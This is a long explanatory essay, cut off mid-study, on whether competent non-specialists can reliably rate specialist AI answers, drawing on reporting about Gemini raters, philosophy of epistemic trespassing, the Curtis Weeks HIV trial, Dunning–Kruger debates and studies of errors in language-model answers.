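# Competent non-specialists as judges of specialist work, and what happens when AI output is taken as authoritative

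## Who judges specialist material, and why it matters

AI companies pay many people to judge text, images and recordings. Some label the material an AI model learns from. Others score a chatbot's answers, or check an answer before somebody acts on it. Much of the material comes from medicine, law, mathematics or another field that takes years to learn, while the people judging it are often able and well educated in something else. Psychologists, computer scientists and the professions have all gathered evidence on how well these people judge, and on what happens once others treat their mistakes as authoritative.

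In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its rules for contractors who rated answers from its chatbot Gemini. The contractors were supplied by GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Until then, they could skip a prompt (a user's question or request) if it lay far outside their knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question assigned to someone with no scientific background. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google had previously told raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip the task. The new internal guidance, which TechCrunch saw, told them: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They should instead "rate the parts of the prompt you understand"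 and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could now skip a prompt only if the prompt or response was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the question to "someone better".

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara answered that raters also judge style, format and other factors, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). She said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. Google told Engadget that the new wording need not affect accuracy, since raters were to rate only what they understood. It also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that it released the same week.

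This reply is partly right. A rater doesn't need to know cardiology to see that a table is broken or that an answer ignores half of the question. The remark about algorithms is less reassuring, because a company that uses faulty ratings to measure its systems can end up preferring the worse version, even if no rating directly affects an algorithm. FACTS Grounding fills only part of the gap, because it tests whether an answer is faithful to the material supplied with the question. If that material is wrong or out of date, a faithful answer will be wrong too.

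The old and new rules also share a weakness, because both leave the rater to decide what he understands. A rater who knows that cardiology is beyond him can skip the question or write the note, but one who wrongly believes he follows it will do neither, and his rating will look like any other.

### Who the raters are

Well before the change, raters were already rushed and judging subjects outside their expertise. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed people at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Pay was as low as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, and workers sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. At that pay and speed, a rater earned 70 cents per response. Google's guidelines let raters grade from "current knowledge or quick web search" and did not require a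 "rigorous fact check". One training example was about the dosage of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Google replied that it did not rely on raters alone to improve the system, Fortune (2023) reported.

Few of these people are unskilled. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes "super raters" at GlobalLogic, who usually held master's or doctoral degrees. One of them, Ricardo Levario, had worked in elementary schools for almost ten years before he began to grade and rewrite AI responses. Super raters earned $20 an hour or more, while generalist raters started at $16 for the same kind of work. A degree brought a higher wage, but nothing in Fraizer's account suggests that it determined which subjects a rater saw. GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters at the time, and a union organiser put the number across all of Google's AI contractors at up to 12,000.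 Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says the first full-time super raters were paid more ($28 to $32) and included writers and teachers. It also reports that GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 contract workers.

The broadest figures come from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, with 15 longer interviews, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced on 30 September 2025. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had no adequate training for. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. The sample is small, and a union that is organising a workforce has reason to look for grievances. The 87% figure also measures how prepared workers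 felt, not how often they were wrong. Still, similar complaints appear in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, which relays interviews in which raters told The Guardian they had assessed medical answers without the qualifications to do so. Its writer, who had done such work for other firms, also remembered time limits too short for a considered result.

Since 2025, AI companies have spent more on subject specialists. That September, Elon Musk's company xAI cut about 500 employees, including a third of its annotation team, and eliminated most posts for "generalist tutors" after a round of skills tests, The Decoder reported. The company advertised for specialist tutors and said it planned to expand that team tenfold, in fields including medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). Other firms were also recruiting specialists.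 Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes Mercor, a San Francisco startup that pays doctors and lawyers to train models, and cites reports that OpenAI had hired former investment bankers.

Companies still hire generalists partly because they cost less. Mercor offered up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry and $50 for a generalist to annotate AI search output and look for errors, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Because a psychiatrist can cost seven times as much, a company will want to know which questions need one.

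Programmes that advertise experts do not always deliver expert judgement. The data supplier Scale AI now advertises verified experts in more than 370 fields in its *Expert AI Training Data*. Yet an earlier Scale programme for Google, "Bulba Experts", took in gibberish and incorrect information from its contributors between March 2023 and April 2024, according to internal documents that Inc. obtained and Futurism summarised. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of people who commission data work, found that they select workers using ad-hoc qualification tasks. Better-paid experts can be rushed too. A communications expert told Bianet, in *Humans in the machine*, that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. Some judgements are also made by AI rather than people. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404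 Media report that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the training work.

### The basic terms

A *specialist* has training and practice in the narrow field a question belongs to. For the lisinopril answer, that could be a cardiologist who treats high blood pressure every week. A *competent non-specialist* is a generally able person, often an expert in another field, who lacks training in this one, such as a tax lawyer who has to judge the same answer. The terms depend on the question, not on rank, so if the next question is about capital gains, the lawyer is the specialist and the cardiologist is the competent non-specialist.

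*Annotation* means attaching a label, rating or correction to an item for use as data. The lawyer who marks the dosage answer "accurate" has annotated it. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) groups annotation with transcription and content moderation as data work. An *answer key* is the set of answers a tester treats as correct when scoring a test or benchmark. If a chemistry test's key lists B but the right answer is C, a model that answers C loses the mark.

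*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets eighty right is well calibrated. If she gets only sixty right, she is *overconfident*, meaning that she is more confident than her accuracy warrants. Good calibration does not require knowledge. A lawyer who admits that she is guessing about lisinopril, and is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, is perfectly calibrated but no use as a judge of the drug. A rule about skipping works for her, though, because she knows when she is guessing.

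*Automation bias* is the habit of relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. A nurse makes a *commission error* when she gives the wrong dose because a program recommended it, even though the chart in front of her shows a different one. She makes an *omission error* when she overlooks a dangerous pair of drugs because the program raised no alarm. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite habit of relying too little on automated output after seeing it fail, as when a doctor who once saw the program make a mistake ignores its next warning, which is correct. Training that makes staff suspicious of every alert may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

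### Labelling, rating and approving

"Human review" can mean writing a label, rating an AI answer, or approving one before use. These tasks require different things of the judge, and much confusion comes from speaking of them as one activity.

The person who writes a label creates the reference that others will measure against. She may have no AI answer, only an X-ray and a choice between "fracture" and "no fracture", though in pre-annotation a machine proposes the label and she accepts or corrects it. She has to know the answer, and if she is wrong, everyone who later uses the label will repeat her mistake.

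Rating is easier than writing in one way, because a rater can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to produce a good one. The danger is that the rater prefers an answer for its clarity and flow and assumes it is also accurate. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes job descriptions that ask for "accuracy, clarity, and natural flow". A good editor can judge clarity and flow in almost any text, but can judge accuracy only with knowledge of the subject or the time and skill to look it up.

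Approval concerns a single case in which somebody is waiting for the result, as when a lawyer signs a court filing or a doctor accepts a suggested diagnosis. A bad judgment can't be averaged out over many others. But the approver has the facts of the case and a professional duty to check them, which raters often lack.

Google's defence holds for ratings of style but not for an answer key. Similarly, evidence that people are good at choosing the better of two chatbot answers does not show that they would catch a wrong answer before acting on it. Employers nonetheless give the same people both stylistic and factual work. Khaleda Khan, a journalist who worked for xAI, told the Reuters Institute that she corrected transcripts, flagged unnatural phrasing and corrected the chatbot when it made up facts about politics and crime.

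### From one verdict to a profession

Suppose a chatbot gives a fluent answer with a starting dose of lisinopril that suits most adults, but doesn't mention that patients with poor kidney function need less. An engineer with three minutes to check the answer finds the same number on a web page and marks the answer "accurate". He notes some doubts, but the label doesn't record them, so they are lost unless the company keeps his note with the label and somebody reads it. Google's statement did not cover what happened to such notes.

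If the company uses the verdict in an answer key, a better model will lose a mark for mentioning kidneys. The company may also use it to train a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which output people will prefer. That would push later systems towards stating doses briefly and confidently. A patient or junior doctor who reads such an answer sees no sign of the engineer or the three minutes he spent on his verdict. If a whole clinic comes to rely on these answers, its staff may stop looking up the dose, which is the most likely way to find the mistake.

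Someone could stop the error at any of these steps, but only if they know what the engineer did not. A second engineer relying on the same web page would not be enough. Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time, so the full sequence is a reconstruction, with better evidence for some steps than for others.

Who judges specialist material has come to matter more as more people read AI output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Human ratings usually enter at that stage, although developers also use other methods.

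### Laypeople, crowd workers and experts outside their field

Studies of "non-experts" draw on different kinds of people. Some researchers test laypeople, members of the public who judge a few items for a study and have no professional standing to lose. Others use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on an online platform. Crowd workers have practice, but they are often paid by the task and work under time pressure. Unlike a layperson's mistakes, which would come from ignorance, theirs may come from rushing.

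Experts who judge outside their own field are the least studied of the three groups, and they are the people whom AI companies and employers are most tempted to trust. Cost is probably one reason they are studied less, since a researcher can recruit many crowd workers for the price of a few surgeons. Findings about the other two groups do not easily apply to them. An engineer may read a table of trial results better than most people do, but he may also be more confident when he misreads it. Researchers have to study such people directly to learn whether the skill outweighs the confidence. GlobalLogic's super raters would have made a good sample, but the reports about them mostly cover wages, degrees and dismissals. They include no data on how accurate the raters were outside their own fields, such as when a former schoolteacher judged answers about cardiology.

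## Why ability in one field produces confidence in another

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. An engineer who spends three minutes on an answer about a blood pressure drug and marks it "accurate" is trespassing in this sense.

His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling went on to claim that very large doses of vitamin C cured the common cold and worked against cancer, and people listened because his reputation was genuine. When medical researchers ran studies and concluded that the vitamin had no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Companies that sold vitamin C financed his campaign for the vitamin and made fortunes.

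The pattern is much older than Pauling. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates questions the politicians, poets and craftsmen of Athens and finds that each of them, because he is good at his own craft, thinks himself wise about everything important. Socrates is explaining what causes this confidence, while philosophers have mostly argued about whether it is ever justified.

### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university department. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A title is not enough to make someone an expert, and an expert can be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. On this definition, a cardiologist can be an outsider within cardiology if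 the question concerns a rare condition she has never studied.

An outsider may lack the relevant evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. An economist who reads a single drug trial may know enough statistics to understand it but not know about earlier trials that contradict it. A historian who has collected every paper on the same drug may be unable to interpret a survival curve. It is harder to tell which Pauling lacked, and Ballantyne does not say.

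Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate questions beyond their competence without trespassing, and objects only when they hold confident opinions about them. Mark Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, also assumes that a person who simply accepts somebody else's word has not judged the matter. So a rater who copies a dose from an official drug label is not trespassing, but he would be if he decided for himself that the dose would suit a patient with failing kidneys.

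Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common because so many questions are "hybridized", meaning that they belong to more than one field. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. For decades, philosophers used thought experiments to study whether people have free will, until neuroscientists and psychologists brought their own evidence. A specialist in any one of these fields is well informed about part of the question and may easily mistake that part for the whole.

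### The argument for lowering one's confidence

Suppose a philosopher believes that people lack free will. She knows that neuroscientists have relevant evidence and skills, and that she is at best a novice in both, so she has formed her belief without some of what she would need to form it reliably. Ballantyne concludes that she has a reason to become less confident, unless she can show that the gap does no harm in her case. This reason concerns how she formed her belief and has no direct bearing on whether people have free will. Philosophers call such evidence *higher-order evidence*.

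Nobody uses all the available evidence. A mechanic may know two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If the short test finds nothing, she can sensibly stop there. Ballantyne agrees, but says that the mechanic has good reason to think the short test is sufficient. The philosopher has reason to think her own methods are insufficient, because she has recognised that the question belongs partly to another field.

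This reply is sound, but it covers only people who recognise that they have crossed into another field. The engineer who checks the dose of lisinopril thinks he is comparing two numbers, not answering a medical question. He may need some knowledge of medicine to see that the question is medical, and without it he wouldn't apply the argument to himself. Ballantyne also leaves open how far a trespasser should lower her confidence. Someone who goes from 95% sure to 90% sure has done what he asks, but will probably behave as before.

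Ballantyne sees two respectable ways to stop trespassing. A trespasser can acquire the missing expertise, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he learned enough neuroscience to assess its claims about free will. Or she can retreat to a narrower question within her own field. A metaphysician might stop saying whether people are free and say only whether freedom is compatible with a world in which every event has a prior cause. Ballantyne warns that even this retreat may fail, because the narrower question also involves other people's work, such as experiments on people's intuitions about freedom and the philosophy of physical laws.

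Google's instruction to rate "the parts of the prompt you understand" is a similar retreat, and it works only if a rater can judge those parts separately from the rest. The correct dose of a drug depends on the patient, so a rater can't judge it separately from the rest of a medical answer, even if it seems that he can. Ballantyne mentions another way to hedge, which is to make the claim conditional on what the other field shows. A rater could write that the dose is right if the patient's kidneys are healthy, but he would already have to know that kidney function affects the dose.

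### Three defences

Trespassers seldom go quietly, and Ballantyne considers three things they might say for themselves.

Experts judging another field may claim that it has nothing relevant to offer. This is sometimes true. Ballantyne dismisses astrology because he thinks its methods are unreliable, though he admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks. But declaring a field worthless is much easier than knowing whether it is. Experts make such declarations even within their own discipline. Ballantyne, a philosopher who specialises in the theory of knowledge, has lost count of the philosophers from other specialities who have told him that the Gettier problem, a famous puzzle about the definition of knowledge, is a complete waste of time.

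They may claim instead that evidence from their own field settles the matter. Ballantyne asks why, in that case, everybody else is still arguing. The question is fair but hardly decisive, since specialists can go on arguing for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

Ballantyne expects that people who judge work outside their field will most often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins has written that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who has called philosophy useless, may believe that his scientific training taught him all the critical thinking he needs. An AI company that hires people with master's degrees to rate answers on every subject relies on the same idea, whether or not anyone there has said so. Ballantyne points out that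 the defence is incomplete even if it is true, because a person with the right skills still lacks the new field's evidence. For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether skills do carry over.

### How far skills carry over

One of the early experiments dates from 1908, and other researchers repeated it in 1941 with boys at an elementary school in Cincinnati. The boys had to hit an underwater target with a BB gun. Light bends at the surface of water, so a boy who aimed at where the target appeared to be was virtually certain to miss. The experimenters explained refraction to one group and told the other only to try to hit the target. When they then changed the target's depth, the boys who understood refraction adjusted better and needed fewer shots.

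So knowledge can carry over, but these boys were still shooting at an underwater target, a few minutes later and in the same place. Psychologists call this *near transfer*. *Far transfer* is a move to a different subject, setting or purpose, such as from astrophysics to the philosophy of mind. Ballantyne reports that researchers are often pessimistic about the evidence for far transfer.

In some of the failures he describes, the two tasks were much more alike. Brazilian children who sold corn and peanuts in the street could do the arithmetic at their stalls, but couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper in a classroom. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare because they didn't see that it had the same underlying structure. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn has said that students' gains from lessons in critical thinking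 mostly don't carry over to other settings.

A different kind of failure, which psychologists call *overzealous transfer*, may do more to explain Pauling. It means applying a skill to a problem it doesn't fit. In one experiment, middle school pupils working through ordinary arithmetic problems were also asked how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters of them gave a number. One boy who had answered 36 explained that you add in problems like this, and that this one had been easy. He added correctly, but the number of animals has nothing to do with the captain's age. Misapplying a skill must feel just like using it competently, and a person with more skills has more of them to misapply.

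Only one of the studies Ballantyne describes at length tested professionals on work near the edge of their field. In 1991 the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave high school seniors and professional historians, some of whom specialised in American history, a set of fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first military clash of the American Revolution. All the historians examined who had written each document and why to decide how far to trust it, while the students interpreted the documents based on their own experience. The specialists in American history did best, followed by the other historians and then the students.

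Those other historians in Wineburg's study are competent non-specialists in the strict sense, and their result is encouraging. But they were still working within history, and a medievalist knows how to treat a doubtful witness from any century. The study is much weaker evidence that a historian can judge a chemistry answer. Ballantyne and Dunning argue in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that the further experts stray from their own field, the less likely they are to transfer their skills successfully. This is because general advice such as "consider other explanations" is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the other explanations are.

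Ballantyne therefore wants to see a track record in the new field. If a classical pianist says he can play jazz like Oscar Peterson without ever having studied it, the sensible response is to ask him to play. Raters working outside their field rarely have such a record, and a degree in another subject doesn't replace it.

### Neighbours, and who draws the boundaries

Several philosophers think Ballantyne is too strict, and their best cases come from fields that overlap. Suppose an oncologist, called in as a consultant, recommends a bone marrow transplant for a haematologist's patient. The haematologist overrules the recommendation because she knows the patient can't absorb enough food to withstand the procedure. She has made a serious decision in oncology, and she was right to. She and the oncologist learned much of the same medicine, and she knows things about this patient that he did not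 take into account, so it would be odd to call her an intruder with a good excuse.

Levy and Varley reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of when to defer, and to whom. By deferring, they mean taking other people's opinions, and the shape of their debates, very seriously. This requirement is better than skill alone because it accounts for Pauling's mistake. He was highly skilled, but when the specialists disagreed with him, he decided that they were frauds.

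In practice, it is hard to see where one field ends and another begins. *Advocacy*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, records their worry about colleagues who move from one subject to another without saying where their expertise stops. Yet the same scientists found it hard to say where it does stop. A doctorate can separate an expert from a well-read layperson, but it does little to separate one area of expertise from the next. Some suggested that a scientist could speak about neighbouring fields at a level well above a layperson's. If climate scientists can't agree where their own expertise ends, a rater with three minutes is unlikely to do better.

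In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith (2021) asks who has the right to draw the boundaries between fields. Smith does not admire Dawkins, but he notes that Dawkins has written mainly about religion for at least a decade and no longer does biology. Ballantyne counts Dawkins as a trespasser, relying on the judgment of philosophers of religion. Several of Smith's readers told him that many scholars of religious studies regard those philosophers as the trespassers.

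Smith argues more broadly that experts certify one another, and that sometimes a whole community of them is wrong. He calls this "squatting". His examples are string theory, which he says won years of acclaim on false promises that physicists could test it, and a school of American macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to reality. Smith says other economists had refuted those models for years without ending the school's influence. If he is right, Ballantyne was too quick to suggest that a continuing argument shows the evidence is inconclusive. But Smith also says that most of the people who exposed these two groups were scholars in adjacent fields, so his examples support criticism from nearby fields better than criticism from distant ones.

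Some evidence suggests that outsiders are useful. The business professors Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear people would be willing to wear. Each group was significantly better at finding novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. But this result concerns novelty. A roofer with an unusual idea about knee pads can leave the skaters to test it, whereas a rater contributes no ideas and is supposed to determine whether other people's ideas work.

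Smith also complains that Ballantyne offers little evidence about the transfer of skills beyond the underwater shooting experiment. This is unfair, because Ballantyne also describes the historians, the Brazilian children and the captain's age. Smith's complaint about costs and benefits is better, since Ballantyne lists the harm that trespassers do but says little about what they discover. Smith names outsiders who were right, including the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who challenged official advice on masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Friend or Foe? (2023)* also calls for a more charitable view of trespassing, and for teaching the public to tell correct information from false. None of this shows how often outsiders are right, because Smith chose successes, Ballantyne chose failures, and famous cases may not be typical.

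### Believing and testifying

For Ballantyne, the trespasser's fault is that she holds a belief with more confidence than she is entitled to. Joshua DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that this misses what is distinctive about trespassing. He thinks an account of the wrong should cover trespassers who never admit to themselves that they are trespassing, whereas Ballantyne's main argument applies to those who do. It should also explain the wrong partly by the trespasser's expertise. Plenty of people hold overconfident beliefs about vitamins, but Pauling was an expert, and people who couldn't check his claims trusted him for that reason. DiPaolo concludes that trespassing is an abuse of expert authority that neglects how vulnerable novices are.

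A surgeon who has firm and foolish views on monetary policy but keeps them to himself does wrong on Ballantyne's account but not on DiPaolo's, because he abuses no one's trust. The accounts also differ, for another reason, on an anonymous rater paid $16 an hour. He may well be overconfident, but he has no authority to abuse, since nobody who reads the chatbot's answer has heard of him. His verdict acquires authority later, when a company describes it as expert review or puts it in an answer key. If DiPaolo is right about what makes trespassing wrong, the company that lends its name to the verdict is more to blame than the rater.

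Experts can trespass on another field without claiming expertise in it. *Pseudoexpertise* makes this point about Tyson, who comments on philosophy without pretending to be a philosopher. The audience may treat such experts as authorities anyway. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed a guideline, which Satta discusses, that experts speaking outside their field should say they are not speaking as experts when people are likely to assume they are. Google asks for a similar disclaimer from raters who lack knowledge of a subject. In *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), Gerken does not condemn all testimony from outside a field, and separately considers scientists who comment on their collaborators' specialities.

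Satta argues that an expert witness should not make claims outside his expertise, even with a disclaimer, if they are the kind that normally only a qualified expert could make. He illustrates the danger with the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV. During an attempted escape in 1988, Weeks said he was going to take somebody with him and spat twice in a guard's face. The state charged him with attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death, although saliva does not transmit HIV.

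The judge admitted four witnesses as experts on the virus. Three of them testified for the prosecution:

- A physician who specialised in infectious diseases said that the risk from spitting was low "but certainly not zero". He cited a study in which the virus had grown in 3 of 55 instances.
- A psychologist with no medical training said that most experts accepted about ten cases of transmission through saliva.
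- An orthopaedic surgeon, who had begun to research AIDS on her own, said that there were documented cases.

The defence called a professor who directed a research programme on HIV. He testified that nobody had shown transmission through saliva, that the virus in saliva was inactive, and that the cases his opponents cited had other explanations. The jury convicted Weeks, and three courts upheld the verdict. The Texas appeals court reasoned that the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said saliva could transmit the virus.

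Among the prosecution's witnesses, the one who knew most about infections was the most cautious, while the psychologist and the surgeon were prepared to cite actual cases. One trial can't show that confidence grows with distance from the subject, and the way lawyers choose witnesses is a simpler explanation. A lawyer who needs a claim that specialists won't make has to look elsewhere. Satta treats the use of a trespasser as a sign that perhaps no qualified expert was willing to say the same thing. Anyone who recruits judges for their readiness to give a clear verdict should expect a similar result, even if every judge is honest.

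The physician's evidence is perhaps more troubling than the surgeon's. Readers of the trial record can easily see that an orthopaedic surgeon is not a virologist, but the physician belonged to the right department and testified carefully. Satta suggests that he may also have been trespassing, in a subtle way, because nothing in the record shows that he had researched HIV. He knew that the virus could grow in saliva samples but seems not to have known that it was inactive there. The charge depended on whether spitting *could* kill, so a risk that was "not zero" was all the prosecution needed.

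### Borrowing a specialist

Ballantyne advises people never to trespass alone. He compares a cross-field colleague to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land. If a colleague from the other field examines the trespasser's answer and thinks it sounds right, the trespasser has better grounds for it, even though she still can't assess the evidence herself. This suits research teams, whose members have time to talk, but a rater who works alone and by the task has no colleague to ask.

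It also requires the trespasser to choose the colleague, as Ballantyne admits in a footnote, and she may not be able to tell whether he represents his field or what to do if equally qualified people disagree with him. Satta is fairly optimistic. He thinks judges, lawyers and jurors can often spot moderate and severe trespassing from the information courts already provide about a witness, such as credentials and track record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is much more pessimistic. A layperson may trust one expert over another because the second has financial interests, but to know how far those interests have compromised him, she would need expertise she doesn't have. On this view, a novice who tries to work out which expert to believe is doing something very close to trespassing.

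Both can be right about different cases. Anyone can notice that a witness on HIV trained as a psychologist, but only someone who knows the relevant fact about saliva can notice that an infectious disease specialist has missed it. Credentials reveal gross mismatches, and an AI company could easily use them to avoid sending cardiology questions to people without medical training. They are far less useful for telling a good cardiologist from one who is a little out of her depth. The Weeks case also shows the limits of spotting a mismatch, since the surgeon admitted in front of the jury that she had no formal training in infectious diseases.

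### Why trespassers feel sure

Pauling gave no sign of knowing that he lacked the expertise he needed, and Ballantyne explains this with the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know, because giving a right answer takes the same knowledge as recognising one. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write faulty sentences and find nothing wrong when he reads them over. Dunning and his colleagues later called this a "double curse".

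The evidence for the effect usually comes from studies in which researchers give people a test, ask how well they think they did compared with others, and sort them by score. The lowest scorers overrate themselves by a wide margin, and the highest scorers tend to underrate themselves a little. Critics object that much of this pattern would appear even if ignorance did not affect how accurately people judge themselves.

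Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that people have only a faint idea of how they compare with others, and that most of them think they are somewhat better than average. Let each person's estimate of his own percentile follow this rule, give or take some random error:

estimate = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

People in the bottom quarter stand, on average, at about the 12.5th percentile, but the rule has them place themselves at about the 54th, more than 40 points too high. People in the top quarter stand on average at the 87.5th percentile and place themselves at about the 76th, about 11 points too low. This is the familiar pattern of large errors at the bottom and small ones at the top. Yet the same rule produced every estimate, so the low scorers in this example have no special inability to judge themselves. The flatness of the rule is a case of *regression to the mean*. When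 two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. The errors are lopsided because of the *better-than-average effect*, the extra 15 points that everybody adds to their own estimate. Without those points, the errors at the two ends would be the same size.

Luck makes the pattern stronger. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their estimates look too high partly because their scores understate their ability. Researchers can remove this effect by using one test to sort people into groups and a second to measure how far they misjudge themselves. To support the double curse, they would also have to show that weak performers are worse than strong ones at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones, because a wide gap between estimate and score doesn't establish this.

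The objection is about what causes the gap, which exists under either explanation. In the invented example, the weakest quarter still believe they are slightly above average. Whichever explanation is correct, people's confidence would be of little help to an employer who lets them decide which questions they are fit to judge.

The Dunning–Kruger effect is also an incomplete explanation of trespassing, because it concerns people who are bad at a task, whatever their other abilities. It implies that a Nobel laureate who knows no medicine would be about as deluded as a bus driver who knows no medicine. Socrates had made a stronger claim, that the craftsmen's success was what misled them. Ballantyne predicts trespassers' self-ignorance from the general effect, which doesn't explain why ability should make matters worse. He comes close to an explanation when he remarks that trespassers sometimes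 know enough to feel that they are not trespassing, but not enough to avoid it. The boy who worked out the captain's age is an example, since a child who couldn't add would have had to say that he didn't know.

Knowledge can also make people more deferential. Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey from Dunning's laboratory, led by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen, about when non-experts dismiss scientists' conclusions. The researchers quizzed respondents on how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim, and asked their views on vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Distrust was overwhelmingly concentrated among people who lacked basic knowledge of the method, many of whom believed that scientists are free to say whatever they like.

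The survey can't show that teaching people the scientific method would make them defer to specialists, because understanding the method and deferring may go together for other reasons, such as schooling. Its respondents were also members of the public, who had no eminence to protect. Pauling understood the scientific method very well and still did not defer to the doctors. General scientific education may well teach most people to respect specialists while leading distinguished people to think they can do without them.

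## What a competent outsider can and cannot check

Overconfident judges would do less harm if mistakes in specialist work were easy to see, but only some are. An outsider reading an answer about lisinopril can spot a misspelt drug name, a dose that changes between paragraphs or a missing reference. He can also tell how well the answer reads and how sure it sounds. He can't see whether the dose is right or a warning is missing, so he has to infer that from what he can see. This often works with human authors, because careless writers are often careless about facts too. It works less well with language models, which can state a wrong fact as neatly and fluently as a right one.

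*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) collected mistakes of both kinds. For the study, scientists, many of them at NASA, asked a question-answering system built on a fairly small language model about their own papers. The system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Anyone with the papers could catch those errors. When asked how diffractive optics are made, the system described their properties and uses instead, and a reader who knows nothing about optics could notice that it hadn't answered the question.

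Another answer expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem". An attentive outsider might notice that the initials don't match and would find the right term, blade vortex interaction, with a search. But the answer also discussed monopole terms, when this kind of noise involves dipole terms, and only someone who knows acoustics would object to that.

Omissions are even harder for an outsider to detect. When one scientist asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it, the system gave a plausible paragraph about a test in which only 8 of 185 microphones had problems. The scientist called the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, where the team had learned most of what it knew about improving the array. Nothing in the paragraph would make an outsider suspect a gap. Another scientist worried that users would not notice when the system had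 ignored a whole section or paper unless they had read the material closely.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also compared how the scientists and the system's developer, a language-processing specialist, described the errors. Of 49 descriptions, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15, and only the developer used 14. Because the developer was working from the scientists' written feedback, these counts show how two kinds of expert classify mistakes, not how many the developer would have found alone.

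Specialists aren't always better than outsiders at catching visible errors either. Ten further scientists judged answers about their own papers, and only one noticed invented citation details without prompting, by chance, because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. At least five found such inventions when given a checklist that included them. Perhaps they had been reading for the science and not the references. A patient outsider with a library catalogue could have checked the references as well as they did.

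### Ten tables of emissions

Researchers can measure how often outsiders catch each kind of error only if they know where the errors are. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in figures on greenhouse gas emissions and had 2,784 US crowd workers check the figures.

Companies usually divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from their own operations, Scope 2 emissions from the electricity they buy, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Each worker saw ten screens, each showing a table from a company report and a suggested value for a particular scope and year. On one screen, a company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020 were 533, "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether this was correct.

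In fact the researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that a language model had made on similar tables. The workers first went through three screens of instructions and two examples. A summary of the rules then stayed at the bottom of every screen. To count, a figure had to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount and not a percentage, be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and belong to the right scope.

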